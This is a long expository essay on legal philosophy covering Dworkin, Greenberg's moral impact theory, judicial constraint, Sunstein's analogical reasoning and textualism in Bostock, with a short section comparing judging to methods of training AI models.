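Dworkin compares law to the rules of a family to answer the objection that if law is part of morality, every law must be just. Suppose parents let their eldest child stay out until eleven at age sixteen, and later regret it. When the next child turns sixteen, fairness may require them to allow the same. What the family's rules now require and what they should have been are both moral questions, but they have different answers.

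Dworkin argues against treating law and morality as two systems. If they were separate, he thinks, we would have to use either law or morality to determine how they are connected. A lawyer who consulted the law to find out whether it includes moral principles would already need to know what the law includes, and a moral argument would be circular in a similar way.

Even Mark Greenberg, who also thinks that legal duties are moral duties, calls the argument "extremely weak" in *The Moral Impact Theory, the Dependence View, and Natural Law* (2016). He points out that the relation between law and morality is a metaphysical question, which we would not expect legal or moral norms to answer. Dworkin denied that philosophers can ask such questions from a neutral standpoint, so his short argument depends on that much larger and more controversial claim.

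Greenberg also objects to Dworkin's definition of legal rights as those that people are entitled to enforce in court on demand. Courts should not enforce the moral duty not to lie, and a natural explanation is that it is not a legal duty. But if "legal duty" just means a duty that courts should enforce, that explanation only restates that courts should not enforce it.

### What a statute changes

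Greenberg's own version, the moral impact theory, defines legal duties as the genuine duties that people have because of the actions of legal institutions. He contrasts these with "paper" obligations. A sociologist can report that Judaism forbids eating meat with milk without thinking that anybody really has a duty to avoid it. Many people understand the American duty to file a tax return by 15 April in the same way, as something recognised in the legal materials that may or may not bind anyone morally, whereas Greenberg thinks a legal duty must be genuine.

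Suppose a legislature sets a limit of 20 miles an hour on roads within 200 metres of a school. Drivers already had a moral duty to take care near children, but it did not specify a speed. The statute changes several morally relevant facts. Citizens have a democratic reason to respect the limit because elected representatives chose it. Parents begin to rely on slower traffic when they let their children cross. Drivers who slow down accept longer journeys, and it would be unfair for others not to do the same. Publishing the fine gives drivers warning, which makes it fair to punish those who speed. Together these facts give drivers a moral duty to stay within the limit, and Greenberg holds that this duty is the law.

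Suppose a contractor misreads the statute and puts the signs 150 metres from the school, and nobody notices for years. The statute's words still cover the outer fifty metres, but drivers have had no fair warning of a limit there, and anyone who brakes that early surprises the cars behind. If these considerations outweigh the democratic reason for following the text, the moral impact theory implies that the legal limit starts at 150 metres. Greenberg gives a similar but more abstract example, in which a company misinterprets a statute and most people come to take part in a scheme slightly different from the one in the text.

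Under Hart's theory, the answer depends on what judges do. If they consistently apply the words of statutes, the limit starts at 200 metres. If they consistently weigh all the moral reasons, Hart's theory gives the same result as Greenberg's. If they have no settled practice for such conflicts, Greenberg thinks Hart must say that the statute creates no legal duty in the disputed stretch.

*Smith v. United States* shows how the theory differs from Dworkin's. A man had offered to trade a gun for cocaine, and a statute increased the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug crime. Greenberg points out in *The moral impact theory of law* (2014) that trading a gun is literally using it, though Congress plausibly meant using it as a weapon. Both readings fit the statute about equally well, so Dworkin's judge would ask which rule is morally better. Greenberg doubts that courts may generally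 choose on that basis. He would ask what duties and liabilities resulted when a majority of legislators voted for those words with that intention. So a judge might think it better to have a rule that also covers trading, and still conclude that Congress had not brought it about.

### Whether social facts can settle their own legal effect

Greenberg's main argument against positivism, in *How Facts Make Law* (2004), starts from the premise that statutes and decisions determine the law rationally. This means there must be reasons, explainable in principle, why a particular vote in the legislature had a particular effect on the law.

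The vote itself cannot supply those reasons. A vote for a text might contribute the literal meaning of the words, what the legislators meant by them, or what the public took them to mean, and the vote doesn't determine which. A positivist can answer that judges treat the literal meaning as decisive. But that is another social fact, and Greenberg can ask why it affects the law at all, and why in that way. He concludes that something independent of legal practices must determine how those practices affect the law. He thinks the best candidates are normative facts, such as facts about what democracy and fairness require.

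Positivists have answered in different ways. Ram Neta argued in 2004 that social facts are generally enough to determine normative ones, a view Greenberg rejects in *On Practices and the Law* (2006). In *A Positivist Route for Explaining How Facts Make Law* (2012), Plunkett accepts the demand for a rational connection, at least for the sake of argument, and argues that a positivist theory can meet it. In *How Practices Make Principles and How Principles Make Rules* (2024), Berman proposes a two-stage account in which a community's practices produce legal principles and the principles produce its rules. Greenberg could still ask why those practices produce those principles.

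But Greenberg's own explanations must stop somewhere too, since he accepts that nothing more basic of the same kind can explain why the most fundamental determinants of law play that role. His explanations stop at moral values, whereas Hart's stop at the practice of officials. Stopping at moral values has some appeal, because fairness is a reason to read a statute one way, and the fact that judges read it that way may not be. A positivist can reply that this confuses a reason to follow a practice with an account of what the practice is. Checkmate ends a game of chess because that is how people play, and we can know this without knowing any good reason for the rule.

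### Whether there is a separate set of legal norms

The American legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz goes further in *Law Is a Moral Practice* (2023). He denies that "the law" exists, if the term means a system of norms separate from morality. When legislatures pass statutes and courts decide cases, they change what people owe one another. Once we know what those changes are, he thinks, there are no further legal norms to find.

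*In What Sense Is Law a Moral Practice?* (Watson, 2024) reconstructs Hershovitz's argument. People use the word "law" for at least eight sets of norms, including those that legal texts express, those that officials enforce and those that ordinary people follow. Hershovitz thinks norms with genuine authority best deserve the name. His main evidence comes from court, where a plaintiff claims that the defendant really owes her something and asks a judge to interfere in the defendant's life because of it. Hershovitz concludes that she is making a moral claim.

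Watson accepts the description but not the conclusion. The plaintiff may be arguing that a statute gives her a right in Raz's sense, one that people can identify from its source alone. She may also assume that judges usually have a moral duty to enforce such rights. Her claim on the judge would then be moral even if the right she relies on is not. Watson adds that lawyers ordinarily distinguish law from morality, as Hershovitz admits, and that it would be odd if they were wrong about what they argue about.

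Hershovitz also warns that lawyers who think of law as separate from morality may stop seeing themselves as subject to moral constraint. That risk may be a reason to teach lawyers differently, but it is weak evidence about what law is. Jiménez, by contrast, offers moral reasons for officials to think like positivists.

### Unjust laws

If every legal duty is a moral duty, then anyone with a legal duty to do something must also have a moral duty to do it. Hasan Dindjer challenges this consequence in *The New Legal Anti-Positivism* (2020). Some laws make people pay for harm they took every care to avoid, and others permit companies to pollute. It is doubtful that morality contains a matching duty or permission in every such case. Democracy, fairness, coordination and people's expectations can give moral force even to a badly chosen rule, but Dindjer argues that they do not do so reliably enough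 to provide a match in every case.

They do help with moderately bad laws. In 1978 California voters passed Proposition 13, which restricted property taxes. Greenberg thinks the measure made the moral situation worse and may have given people a duty to try to repeal it, but still created legal duties about how to assess the tax.

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 is much harder to reconcile with this view. It required state officials to help capture people who had escaped from slavery, and no official could have had a moral duty to do that. Greenberg seems to have to say that the Act created a legal duty only on paper, and that a historian who writes that officials broke the law by refusing is mistaken. He limits his theory to a class of legal systems that includes those of the United States and Britain. This limit may exclude some tyrannies, but it does not obviously exclude an American statute.

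Greenberg describes another version of the view, in which legal duties are the duties a government's actions would create if the government were perfectly legitimate. On this version, an illegitimate government can make law. But even a perfectly legitimate government could hardly create a duty to return people to slavery. Accepting this version also means giving up the claim that legal duties are always duties people actually have.

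Watson raises a milder problem with the example of a driver who reaches a stop sign on an empty plain, can see for miles, and is in a hurry for a morally important reason. It seems natural for the driver to think, "The law requires me to stop, but should I?" On the one-system view, knowing that the law requires stopping appears to settle whether the driver should stop. Schaus (2015), in *How To Think About Law as Morality*, tries to preserve the driver's question by allowing that other duties can outweigh a legal one. That works if there is at least some moral duty to stop, but a critic can doubt that there is any when stopping would benefit nobody.

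### Moral duties that are not law

The theory may also count too much as law. If a government persecutes a minority, its actions give people a moral duty to protect the victims, but nobody would call that a legal duty. Greenberg answers that legal duties must arise in the "legally proper way". He thinks legal institutions are supposed to improve the moral situation, so creating duties by doing harm that others must then undo is a defective way of making law. He admits that his account of the proper way is incomplete.

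Murder raises the reverse problem, because it was wrong before any legislature acted. Greenberg therefore includes duties that institutions alter or reinforce. Morality forbids sex with children but does not set an exact age of consent. A statute can set one and fix the punishment.

Positivists can also hold that law is supposed to improve the moral situation. Shapiro, for example, gives law a moral aim, but he does not conclude that a law creates no legal duty when it fails to achieve that aim. Greenberg needs a further argument for that conclusion.

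### How lawyers read statutes

Lawyers who want to know what a statute requires normally read it, and seldom ask how its enactment changed anyone's moral duties. Watson's *In Defense of the Standard Picture* (2022) argues that Greenberg's theory therefore does not match how lawyers and judges reason, and that it cannot explain why they agree so much. If the law depended on the balance of all the relevant moral reasons, people could reasonably dispute much that lawyers now treat as settled. Watson thinks a legal text's contribution to the law is simply the directive it communicates.

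Greenberg distinguishes the everyday level, at which lawyers work out what the law is, from the fundamental level, which explains why their methods are correct. Stability and people's expectations might make it morally best for a statute to have the effect its words suggest. A lawyer could then find the law just by reading the statute, as in Dworkin's easy cases.

This is a better answer to the complaint about how lawyers and judges reason than to the one about agreement. Lawyers disagree about democracy and fairness, so the theory has to explain why they would all give the same weight to a statute's words. Perhaps they can agree without giving the words the same weight, because most moral outlooks contain some reason to follow a clear and widely known text. In that case the theory would predict agreement about ordinary speed limits and disagreement about cases like *Smith*, which is roughly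 what we find. But positivism predicts the same pattern without assuming that so many moral outlooks converge.

### Whether the view needs the norms it rejects

Andrei Marmor, an exclusive positivist, and Watson both argue that the one-system view presupposes norms based on sources. The view's defenders explain legal duties partly by how statutes help people coordinate and form expectations. But people need something to coordinate around, and Watson thinks they coordinate around the norm that the statute created.

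In *What Is Non-Positivism?*, the most recent defence of the view, Crummey (2025) rejects the idea that we must define a practice in legal terms before asking about its moral effects. Crummey borrows a comparison with promising. Raz begins with a concept of promising as communicating an intention to bind oneself. The philosopher T.M. Scanlon begins with a moral principle against deceiving people after leading them to expect something, and uses it to work out which words and acts count as promises. Crummey thinks followers of Dworkin approach law as Scanlon approaches promising, asking what moral difference an enactment makes rather than trying to analyse a shared concept of law. On this reading, many criticisms of the one-system view fail because they treat it as a rival analysis of that concept.

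Crummey concedes that a moral account still needs some agreed idea of the practice it evaluates. In the school example, that account has to include the legislature's vote, the words of the statute, the signs and what drivers expect. These are social facts, and describing them does not commit anyone to a separate system of legal norms. Drivers slow down at the signs because they believe the limit starts there. On Watson's view that belief is false, because the statute's limit starts fifty metres earlier, but a false belief can still create expectations.

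But if, as Crummey argues, the one-system view is not an account of the shared concept of law, positivists remain free to give one. Watson would keep both inquiries and reserve the word "law" for norms based on sources. A driver who learns of the contractor's mistake could then ask where the statute puts the limit and, separately, where a court ought to enforce it.

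## Whether legal constraints make moral reasoning different

Dworkin and the defenders of the one-system view think that moral reasons help determine what the law is. Yet lawyers don't argue as if they were simply asking what would be best. They quote definitions, rely on decisions they dislike and abandon good arguments because a higher court has rejected them. This might be a separate kind of reasoning, or it might be ordinary moral reasoning about a situation in which legislatures and courts have already acted. Someone who has promised to help a friend on Saturday is still thinking morally, even though they no longer ask what the best use of Saturday would be.

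### What constrains a judge

Suppose a statute requires landlords to return a tenant's deposit within thirty days or pay the tenant twice the amount. A landlord returns a deposit on the thirty-first day because she spent a week in hospital. The trial judge thinks it would be fairest to excuse her.

The wording of the statute limits which questions the judge can ask. A friend of both parties might start by asking whether thirty-one days was soon enough, but the judge cannot, because the statute sets a limit of thirty days. If the statute had said "within a reasonable time", the judge could have asked that too.

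The judge might consider reading an exception for illness into the statute, much as the court in *Riggs* refused to apply the statute of wills to a murderer. But suppose a higher court rejected such an exception five years ago. Precedent binds lower courts to the decisions of higher ones and, less strictly, binds a court to its own earlier decisions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay comparing judges with AI models, quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah's remark that a system of precedent makes judges sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. Precedent would only be advice if judges could set it aside whenever they disagreed with it.

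Even when no precedent settles a case, Dworkin's requirement of fit limits which principles a judge can use. A judge might propose the principle that nobody should be penalized for a delay they could not prevent. If courts regularly enforce tax and filing deadlines against people who were ill, that principle fits the law poorly, even though no single decision rules it out.

A judge must be consistent across cases, whereas a private lender may forgive one debt and collect another. A judge who made a landlord pay last month after a flooded road delayed him by a day needs a reason to treat illness differently. The judge must also be willing to excuse the next sick landlord, even if that landlord is much less sympathetic.

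Some improvements to the law are outside a judge's role. The judge may think sixty days would be a better deadline, but setting deadlines is the legislature's job. Waldron (2009), in *Judges as moral reasoners*, adds that a judge decides in the name of a whole society. Many members of that society reason from different moral premises, and the judge, unlike someone making a private decision, may have a duty to take their views into account.

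Judges usually also have to give public reasons. If the landlord's good manners influenced the judge, the judge could not say so in a written opinion. This constraint is weaker than it seems, because a judge can decide for one reason and publish another. Even so, the published reason matters because later lawyers will cite it.

Finally, the tenant can appeal, which lets other judges enforce the existing standards against a judge who ignores them. Appeal doesn't add a new standard. Judges on the highest court have the most power, but no higher court can check them in this way.

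The trial judge therefore orders the landlord to pay double. The judge can believe both that excusing her would have been morally better if the statute and the precedent had not existed, and that a trial judge is right to enforce them. Dworkin accepted a similar limit on his own views. According to The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts*, he believed that equal citizenship requires a decent minimum of housing, nutrition and medical care, but that American courts could not insist on this minimum because it would not fit the country's constitutional system.

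### Integrity and justice

Dworkin explains results like these by separating integrity from justice. Justice concerns what rights people ought to have. Integrity requires a government to act on coherent principles, which it can do even when its citizens disagree about justice. He argues for this distinction using what he calls checkerboard statutes, which settle a moral disagreement by drawing an arbitrary line. The abortion statute based on women's year of birth is one example. Crowe's *Dworkin on the Value of Integrity* quotes another, a law that forbids racial discrimination on buses but permits it in restaurants.

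Justice alone does not easily explain what is wrong with such a law. Someone who thinks all racial discrimination is unjust should prefer a law that stops some of it to no law at all. The legislators may also have acted responsibly, if each voted to give their own convictions as much effect as possible. Dworkin answers that the state lacks integrity, because its rule for restaurants is wrong under the principle that justifies its rule for buses.

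Robert Westmoreland argues that we can condemn checkerboard statutes without appealing to integrity. One alternative is that justice itself requires governments to treat like cases alike. If a statute banned segregation on buses but allowed it in restaurants, the restaurant customers would then have a complaint of injustice, even though segregating the buses too would help nobody.

Crowe suggests that integrity matters only as a means to other values. Someone drafting a policy statement for a political party must keep it consistent with the party's platform, because the statement is supposed to advance the platform's principles. Similarly, Crowe thinks, people expect laws to serve basic principles behind the legal system, and they object to checkerboard statutes because those statutes don't. This is simpler than treating integrity as valuable in itself. But nobody has written down the legal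 system's principles the way a party writes down its platform, and people who disagree about justice will probably disagree about what those principles are.

For Dworkin, a judge must normally follow integrity even when the judge thinks the result is unjust, as in the deposit case. But if the result is deeply immoral, the judge may have to choose between enforcing the law, lying about what the law is, and resigning.

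It is harder to explain why anyone should stand by past decisions they now think mistaken. A government could treat everyone as equals by adopting better principles and applying them consistently from now on. Waldron (2019), in *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*, finds no explanation in Dworkin's later books of why equality requires more than this, and develops one from *Law's Empire*. If each new majority repealed its opponents' statutes and behaved as though those opponents had never governed, the losers would have little reason to regard the law as theirs. If both sides' past victories continue to count, people can lose a political fight and still see themselves as members of the same community.

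This gives judges a moral reason to respect past decisions, whether or not those decisions were right. That reason seems strongest for statutes that people fought over, and weaker for an obscure ruling about sick landlords that neither side cared about. For that ruling, a stronger reason may be that landlords and tenants have relied on it.

### Whether the constraints collapse

A critic can reply that the constraints limit judges less than they seem to, because a judge must make moral judgments to apply them. The higher court's opinion may leave unclear whether illness never excuses a late deposit, or only does not excuse a landlord who could have asked somebody else to send the money. The judge then has to decide how general the precedent is, and may do so by asking which version makes better sense. Similarly, the principle about unavoidable delays fits the law badly only if the decisions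 on tax deadlines were correct, so a judge can make the principle fit by treating enough of those decisions as mistakes.

Dworkin's theory is especially open to this objection because it lets an interpretation fit past decisions less closely if it is morally better. If judges use their moral views to decide how much fit is enough, how general a precedent is and which past decisions count as mistakes, then the requirement of fit may constrain them only as much as those views allow.

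Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013) raises this worry about Dworkin's comparison between judging and writing a novel in turns. The writers of the television series *Dallas* killed off a main character, Bobby Ewing, then brought him back by revealing that a whole season had been a dream. The new episode was technically consistent with everything viewers had seen, but it freed the writers from a year of plot. A court can do something similar when it finds a clever reason to set aside a line of cases.

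Dworkin's own conclusions can add to the suspicion. He thought fit ruled out a constitutional right to medical care, but *Virtues and Verdicts* notes that he criticised the Supreme Court for refusing to recognise a dying patient's right to a doctor's help with suicide. Both conclusions may be correct, but someone with different moral views might read the same cases and find a right to medical care and no right to assisted suicide.

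The collapse argument shows that applying these constraints can take moral judgment, but not that judges can always reach the outcome they prefer. Whether a promise made under a misunderstanding still binds is also a moral question, and an honest person may conclude that the promise binds while wishing it did not. Similarly, the judge in the deposit case can think the precedent harsh and still decide that it covers this landlord, because tenants have relied on it and trial judges should not undermine higher courts. These are moral reasons for deference, and they differ from the reasons for excusing the landlord.

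This reply works for a judge who cares about reliance, fair warning and the authority of other institutions. It offers no protection against a judge who gives these things no weight, or who always finds that they support the outcome the judge prefers. An appeal court provides some protection, because it can reverse such a judge whatever the judge believes. The collapse argument is therefore much stronger against supreme courts than against trial courts. In *Dobbs* (2022), for example, the United States Supreme Court overruled its own decision in *Roe v. Wade*, which a trial judge who thought *Roe* mistaken could not have done.

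A positivist can also reply that officials' practice can settle some questions about how precedent works, such as whether trial courts must follow appeal courts. A judge can learn that rule without deciding whether it is a good one. Judges would then need moral judgment only where the practice leaves a question open, as it often does about how broadly a precedent applies.

Waldron compares legal reasoning with reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy associated with John Rawls. Someone using it adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they agree. Lawyers do something similar, since particular cases can also count against an attractive principle in law. But a judge cannot drop a statute the way a philosopher can give up a moral judgment that doesn't fit.

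Waldron prefers a view of adjudication in which legal and moral considerations mix at every stage, rather than one in which judges find the law first and reason morally afterwards. On this view, a consideration may carry weight partly because earlier courts relied on it. Waldron largely accepts the objection that judges also have moral reasons for deferring to texts and precedents. But he thinks these reasons are so complicated and distinctive that the usual standards for good moral reasoning may not apply to the resulting reasoning.

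That seems right about how judges reason, so whether legal reasoning is a different kind of reasoning matters less. If the reasons for obeying a statute are moral, then legal reasoning is moral in a broad sense. A good moral philosopher could still be bad at legal reasoning, by following an argument past the point where a precedent blocks it. Waldron also suggests that, on some fundamental questions about rights, we may prefer legislators who argue less carefully but can address the moral question directly.

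### Deciding without a deep theory

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks judges can often avoid deep moral theory by reasoning from one case to another. Sunstein's *Analogical Reasoning* (2021) describes how this works. Suppose a landlord returns a deposit late because her bank's computers failed. The judge notices that the case resembles that of the landlord in hospital, whom the law did not excuse, and looks for a principle that explains the earlier result. The principle might be that landlords bear the risk of problems on their own side. Since that also covers the bank failure, this landlord must pay too. Sunstein calls finding the principle the crucial and most difficult step.

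The principle does not have to be very deep. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) argues that people in legal disputes try to agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on anything more fundamental. One judge may accept the principle about landlords because tenants are often poor, and another because clear deadlines reduce disputes. They can sign the same opinion without agreeing on which reason is better. Sunstein thinks this helps people with different values live together and show one another respect.

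Sunstein also thinks grand principles can constrain judges less than analogies do. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Holmes upheld the forced sterilisation of a woman in a state institution. According to Caputo, Sunstein objects that Holmes offered analogies but really reasoned from a very general idea of public welfare, without testing it against the narrower principles that might explain the earlier cases.

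Any two cases, however, are alike in countless ways. Neither the landlord whose bank failed nor the one in hospital could prevent the delay, but the first chose her bank and the second did not choose to be ill. Alexander (1996), in *Bad beginnings*, calls the idea of a distinctive analogical reasoning in law "a fantasy". Even if that is too strong, a judge cannot tell from the analogy which similarities matter. Caputo reports that Sunstein later accepted much of this point and wrote, rather as Dworkin might have, that judges must ask which principle is actually better.

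Judges who reach an incompletely theorized agreement may also disagree about new cases. The two judges agreed about the bank failure for different reasons. If the next tenant is a rich company, the judge who was protecting poor tenants may want an exception, and their shared opinion may leave open whether there is one. Sunstein's method therefore lets judges postpone some moral disagreements and decide many cases with modest moral premises, but they still need moral judgment to choose between competing analogies.

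### Two ways of judging and two ways of training AI

Caputo compares these theories with two ways of training AI models to behave well. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles, and a model uses them to judge possible answers. Training then makes the favoured answers more likely. Caputo likens Dworkin's test of justification to this process, and the test of fit to the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from a very large amount of text.

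The second comparison is looser, as Caputo partly acknowledges. Dworkin's judge rejects an interpretation that states no principle of justice, but a model in early training does not test its data this way. A model also tends to absorb whatever view is most common in its training text, whereas one supreme court ruling can outweigh a thousand contrary opinions because the court had the power to decide.

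Written principles can be vague for a model just as they can for a judge. Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity. This worked surprisingly well, though more specific principles gave better control over particular behaviour. The model had to interpret "good for humanity" from its training data. Caputo compares this to Dworkin's concession that a judge's way of balancing values may become "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis".

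Researchers at the University of Washington proposed a counterpart to Sunstein's approach, a method that uses decided cases to guide a model. They collected legal questions, some from an online forum, and asked legal experts which facts, such as whether children were involved, would change the best answer. A language model then produced variations on the cases, and members of the public judged possible answers to them. When Caputo described the method, nobody had yet used it to train a model. The method has the same problem as Sunstein's approach, because experts chose which differences mattered, and the examples do not determine how a model will extend them to a new case.

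*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo 2024), an earlier paper drawing on Hart and Sunstein, suggests combining the two methods. When people endorse a principle such as fairness, a model would generate examples and ask which of them match what they meant. People who chose different principles might agree about the same example, which would give developers an incompletely theorized agreement to build on. Caputo admits that a model might generate mostly typical examples and miss the disputed ones. Examples also may not settle conflicts between the principles themselves. For those conflicts, the 2026 essay recommends higher-level principles, such as one that normally respects majority opinion but gives it less weight where basic rights are at stake.

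Somebody has to choose those higher-level principles. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that an AI judge needs its values fixed in advance, whereas the values in a hard case have to be settled in the act of judging it. Using AI to decide such cases would therefore move a political choice from the courtroom to the system's designers. They think this will remain true however capable AI becomes. That is less certain, since a model might also revise how it weighs competing values in response to the arguments in a case. Its training would still influence the result, as upbringing and legal education do for a human judge.

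## Whether textualism and originalism keep moral judgment out

If judges' moral views can affect how they read precedents and which principles they think fit the law, one remedy is to tie judges more closely to the words of legal texts. Textualists hold that a statute means what a reasonable reader would have taken its words to mean when the legislature enacted it, whatever individual legislators hoped to achieve. Originalists hold that a constitution keeps the meaning it had when people adopted it. Antonin Scalia (1936–2016), a justice of the United States Supreme Court, was the best-known defender of both views.

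Marmor (2013), in *Meaning and Belief in Constitutional Interpretation*, explains that Scalia could claim to ask the same question as a textualist reading statutes and as an originalist reading the Constitution: what would a reasonable listener who knew the background have understood? The two approaches can seem inconsistent because he refused to consult the debates in which legislators explained their statutes, yet his constitutional opinions are full of eighteenth-century history. But answering the question for an old text takes historical research, because the language may have changed and the background is less familiar.

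This method seems to keep moral judgment out because how people used words in the past is a matter of fact. For example, the Constitution promises to protect the states against "domestic violence". A historian can discover that in 1787 this meant riots and uprisings without judging whether it ought to mean that. For positivists, this is a strong example of law that people can identify from social facts.

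### Three textualist readings of one statute

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the majority opinion and both dissents claimed to use textualism. Gerald Bostock had worked for the county for ten years as a child welfare advocate. Soon after he joined a gay softball league, the county fired him for conduct "unbecoming" an employee. He sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of that individual's sex. The Court decided his case together with those of a gay skydiving instructor and a transgender funeral home worker, and ruled for the employees, six to three.

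Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, assumed for the sake of argument that "sex" in 1964 meant only being biologically male or female. He read "because of" as setting a but-for test, in which a judge changes one thing and sees whether the outcome changes. He read "discriminate against" as treating someone worse than others in a similar position, and he read the statute as protecting each individual, not men and women as groups. Gorsuch then imagined a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and are alike in every way except their sex. If their employer fires only the man, it fires him for something it accepts in the woman, so his sex is a but-for cause.

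Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that a survey of every living American in 1964 would have found hardly anyone who understood the words that way. He compared the majority's opinion to a pirate ship sailing under a textualist flag. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented separately and accused Gorsuch of following literal meaning when judges should follow ordinary meaning. He wrote that a baby stroller is literally a vehicle, but no good judge would apply a ban on vehicles in the park to one. The ordinary meaning of a phrase can also differ from the literal meaning of its words, as "cold war" does not mean any war fought in winter.

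### Where the choices enter

A textualist has to decide whose understanding counts. Kavanaugh noted that Bostock would have told his friends he lost his job for being gay, not for being a man. Gorsuch agreed but replied that people in conversation mention only the most informative cause, whereas the legal test covers every but-for cause. So Kavanaugh reads "because of" as an ordinary speaker would, while Gorsuch reads it as someone who also knows how courts use the phrase.

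Gorsuch and Kavanaugh also consulted different contexts. Kavanaugh looked across federal law and found that whenever Congress wanted to ban discrimination based on sexual orientation, it named sexual orientation separately from sex. Gorsuch relied mainly on Title VII and the Court's earlier decisions about it. In a summary by the legal scholar William Eskridge, reported by OnLabor, Gorsuch focused on the statute's words, Alito on how people would have read them in 1964, and Kavanaugh on how they read in light of the whole federal code.

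Judges also have to choose a level of generality. People in 1964 understood the words of Title VII and also had expectations about which cases it would cover. Gorsuch counted only the words. He noted that courts had already applied Title VII to men who sexually harass other men, which few people in 1964 would have predicted. If expectations counted, he wrote, judges would have to decide whose expectations mattered, when those people must have formed them and how specifically to describe the case. He thought none of these questions had an obvious answer.

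A similar problem arises within Gorsuch's own but-for test. The employers argued that changing Bostock's sex also changes his sexual orientation, because a woman attracted to men is straight. To isolate the effect of sex, they said, the Court should compare him with a lesbian, whom the county would also have fired. Gorsuch replied with the example of an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. On the employers' reasoning, a court should compare a woman who wants to be a mechanic with a man who wants to be a secretary. Because this employer would reject both, the reasoning implies that it does not discriminate, which nobody believes.

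This reply is strong, but it depends more on a comparison with another case than on dictionary definitions. The essay *Text Is Not Enough* concludes that the meaning of the words cannot decide *Bostock* without the kind of reasoning by analogy common-law judges use. Gorsuch would say the comparison only exposes a mistake about what the words already require.

Textualists also use canons, which are rules of thumb for reading legal texts. Kavanaugh relied on the presumption that different wording carries a different meaning. The employers relied on the canon that Congress does not hide "elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it does not make large changes through vague or minor provisions. Gorsuch admitted that the change was large but rejected the argument because Title VII is a major statute written in broad terms. The text doesn't establish how important a change is or how prominent a provision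 is, so a judge must decide both to apply that canon.

Finally, the meaning of a text may not settle the case. None of the three *Bostock* opinions said this had happened. Originalists who accept that it can happen call the next step "construction", to distinguish it from interpretation, and Marmor thinks quite a lot of it is necessary. A judge at this step is in the same position as Hart's judge with the toy car, and Raz would say that the court is using a directed power.

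Some of these choices are not moral. How Americans used "because of sex" in 1964 is a linguistic question, and someone with no view about discrimination could follow all three opinions and prefer one. The vote is also some evidence that the method restrains judges, because Gorsuch and Chief Justice John Roberts, both appointees of Republican presidents, joined four appointees of Democratic presidents in a result that many Republicans disliked.

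But Gorsuch gave a moral reason at one step of his argument. He warned that courts that discount unexpected applications of a statute will tend to do so when the people who benefit are unpopular. He observed that nobody had objected when courts applied a disability statute to post offices, but Pennsylvania argued that Congress had never imagined applying it to prisons. This is a fairness argument for following a statute's words rather than the applications people expected, and it doesn't depend on how English speakers used the word "sex".

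### What "cruel" refers to

The Eighth Amendment forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and "cruel", unlike the disputed words in *Bostock*, is a moral term. Dworkin and Scalia argued about what the phrase means in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997), a book built around an essay by Scalia.

Dworkin distinguished two kinds of originalism. Expectation originalists read the Constitution according to what its authors expected it to do, and semantic originalists read it according to what its words meant. *Dworkin vs. Scalia* (2020), a set of course notes from Pomona College, retells his example of a boss who tells an employee to hire the best person for the job, expecting that person to be the boss's nephew. If a stranger is better qualified, an employee who hires the stranger has done what the boss said, though not what the boss expected.

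Scalia agreed that semantic originalism was better. According to notes for another Pomona College class, his work on statutes gave him a reason to prefer it. In *Holy Trinity* (1892), the Supreme Court let a New York church hire an English clergyman although a statute forbade bringing in foreigners under contract for "labor or service of any kind". The Court reasoned that Congress had been thinking of manual workers. Scalia thought the decision was wrong, but expectation originalism would have supported it.

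Dworkin thought this was a problem for Scalia. If the words of the Eighth Amendment forbid cruel punishments, they forbid whatever punishments really are cruel. Its framers accepted the death penalty, but they could have been mistaken about whether it was cruel, just as the boss was mistaken about the nephew. Scalia replied that the amendment is abstract in a different way. According to *Long Live Original Principles* (2016), a student's blog post that quotes the exchange, he thought it abstracts "the existing society's assessment of what is cruel". A judge could apply this standard to a punishment nobody had heard of in 1791, such as shocks from an electric cattle prod, by asking whether people then would have thought it cruel.

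On Dworkin's reading, a judge needs moral judgment to find out what the amendment forbids, while on Scalia's the judge needs history. People in 1791 had no opinion about cattle prods, so the judge has to extend their standards to a new case. That takes skill at moral reasoning, but the judge can do it without endorsing the standards, just as the foreign scholar can work out how much equality matters in Canadian law. If people in 1791 disagreed about the relevant standards, however, there may be no historical answer.

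Dworkin defended his reading partly by appealing to the choice of words. He argued that people who wanted to ban only the punishments they already thought cruel could have used more specific words, so their choice of a general one suggests that they meant to lay down a principle. Marmor agrees with Dworkin's conclusion but thinks this argument fails. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), an importer claimed that tomatoes were exempt from a duty on vegetables because they are botanically fruit. The Court agreed about the botany but upheld the duty because tomatoes are vegetables in everyday speech. Lawmakers can therefore use a general word according to common beliefs about a thing, even when those beliefs do not match its real nature.

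People also use general words in Dworkin's way. Marmor takes an example from the philosopher John Perry, in which a philosophy department resolves to hire for "philosophical talent". Everyone who votes for the resolution thinks that talent consists of logical rigour. Years later, members with different ideas about philosophy could reasonably claim to follow the resolution by hiring people the original members would have rejected. Both uses are normal, and the word "cruel" does not settle which one the amendment's drafters intended.

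Marmor thinks the choice between the readings depends on what constitutions are for. If the aim is to protect certain principles from later majorities, it makes sense to keep the understanding people had when they adopted them. If it is troubling for one generation to impose its moral opinions on later ones, there is reason to let judges apply the words as people now understand them. Marmor finds the second view more plausible, but insists that the argument for it is moral.

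An originalist might object that speakers, not listeners, normally decide what kind of statement they are making. Marmor answers that this is not always true, since readers of a novel partly decide for themselves how to approach it, and a constitution also addresses many generations. The comparison helps, but people can go to prison for misreading a law, and those who must obey a text may have a stronger claim to know what its authors meant. Historical evidence could also sometimes show which use of a word the authors intended. Marmor accepts that some context is always available, so his argument is most persuasive where there is little of it.

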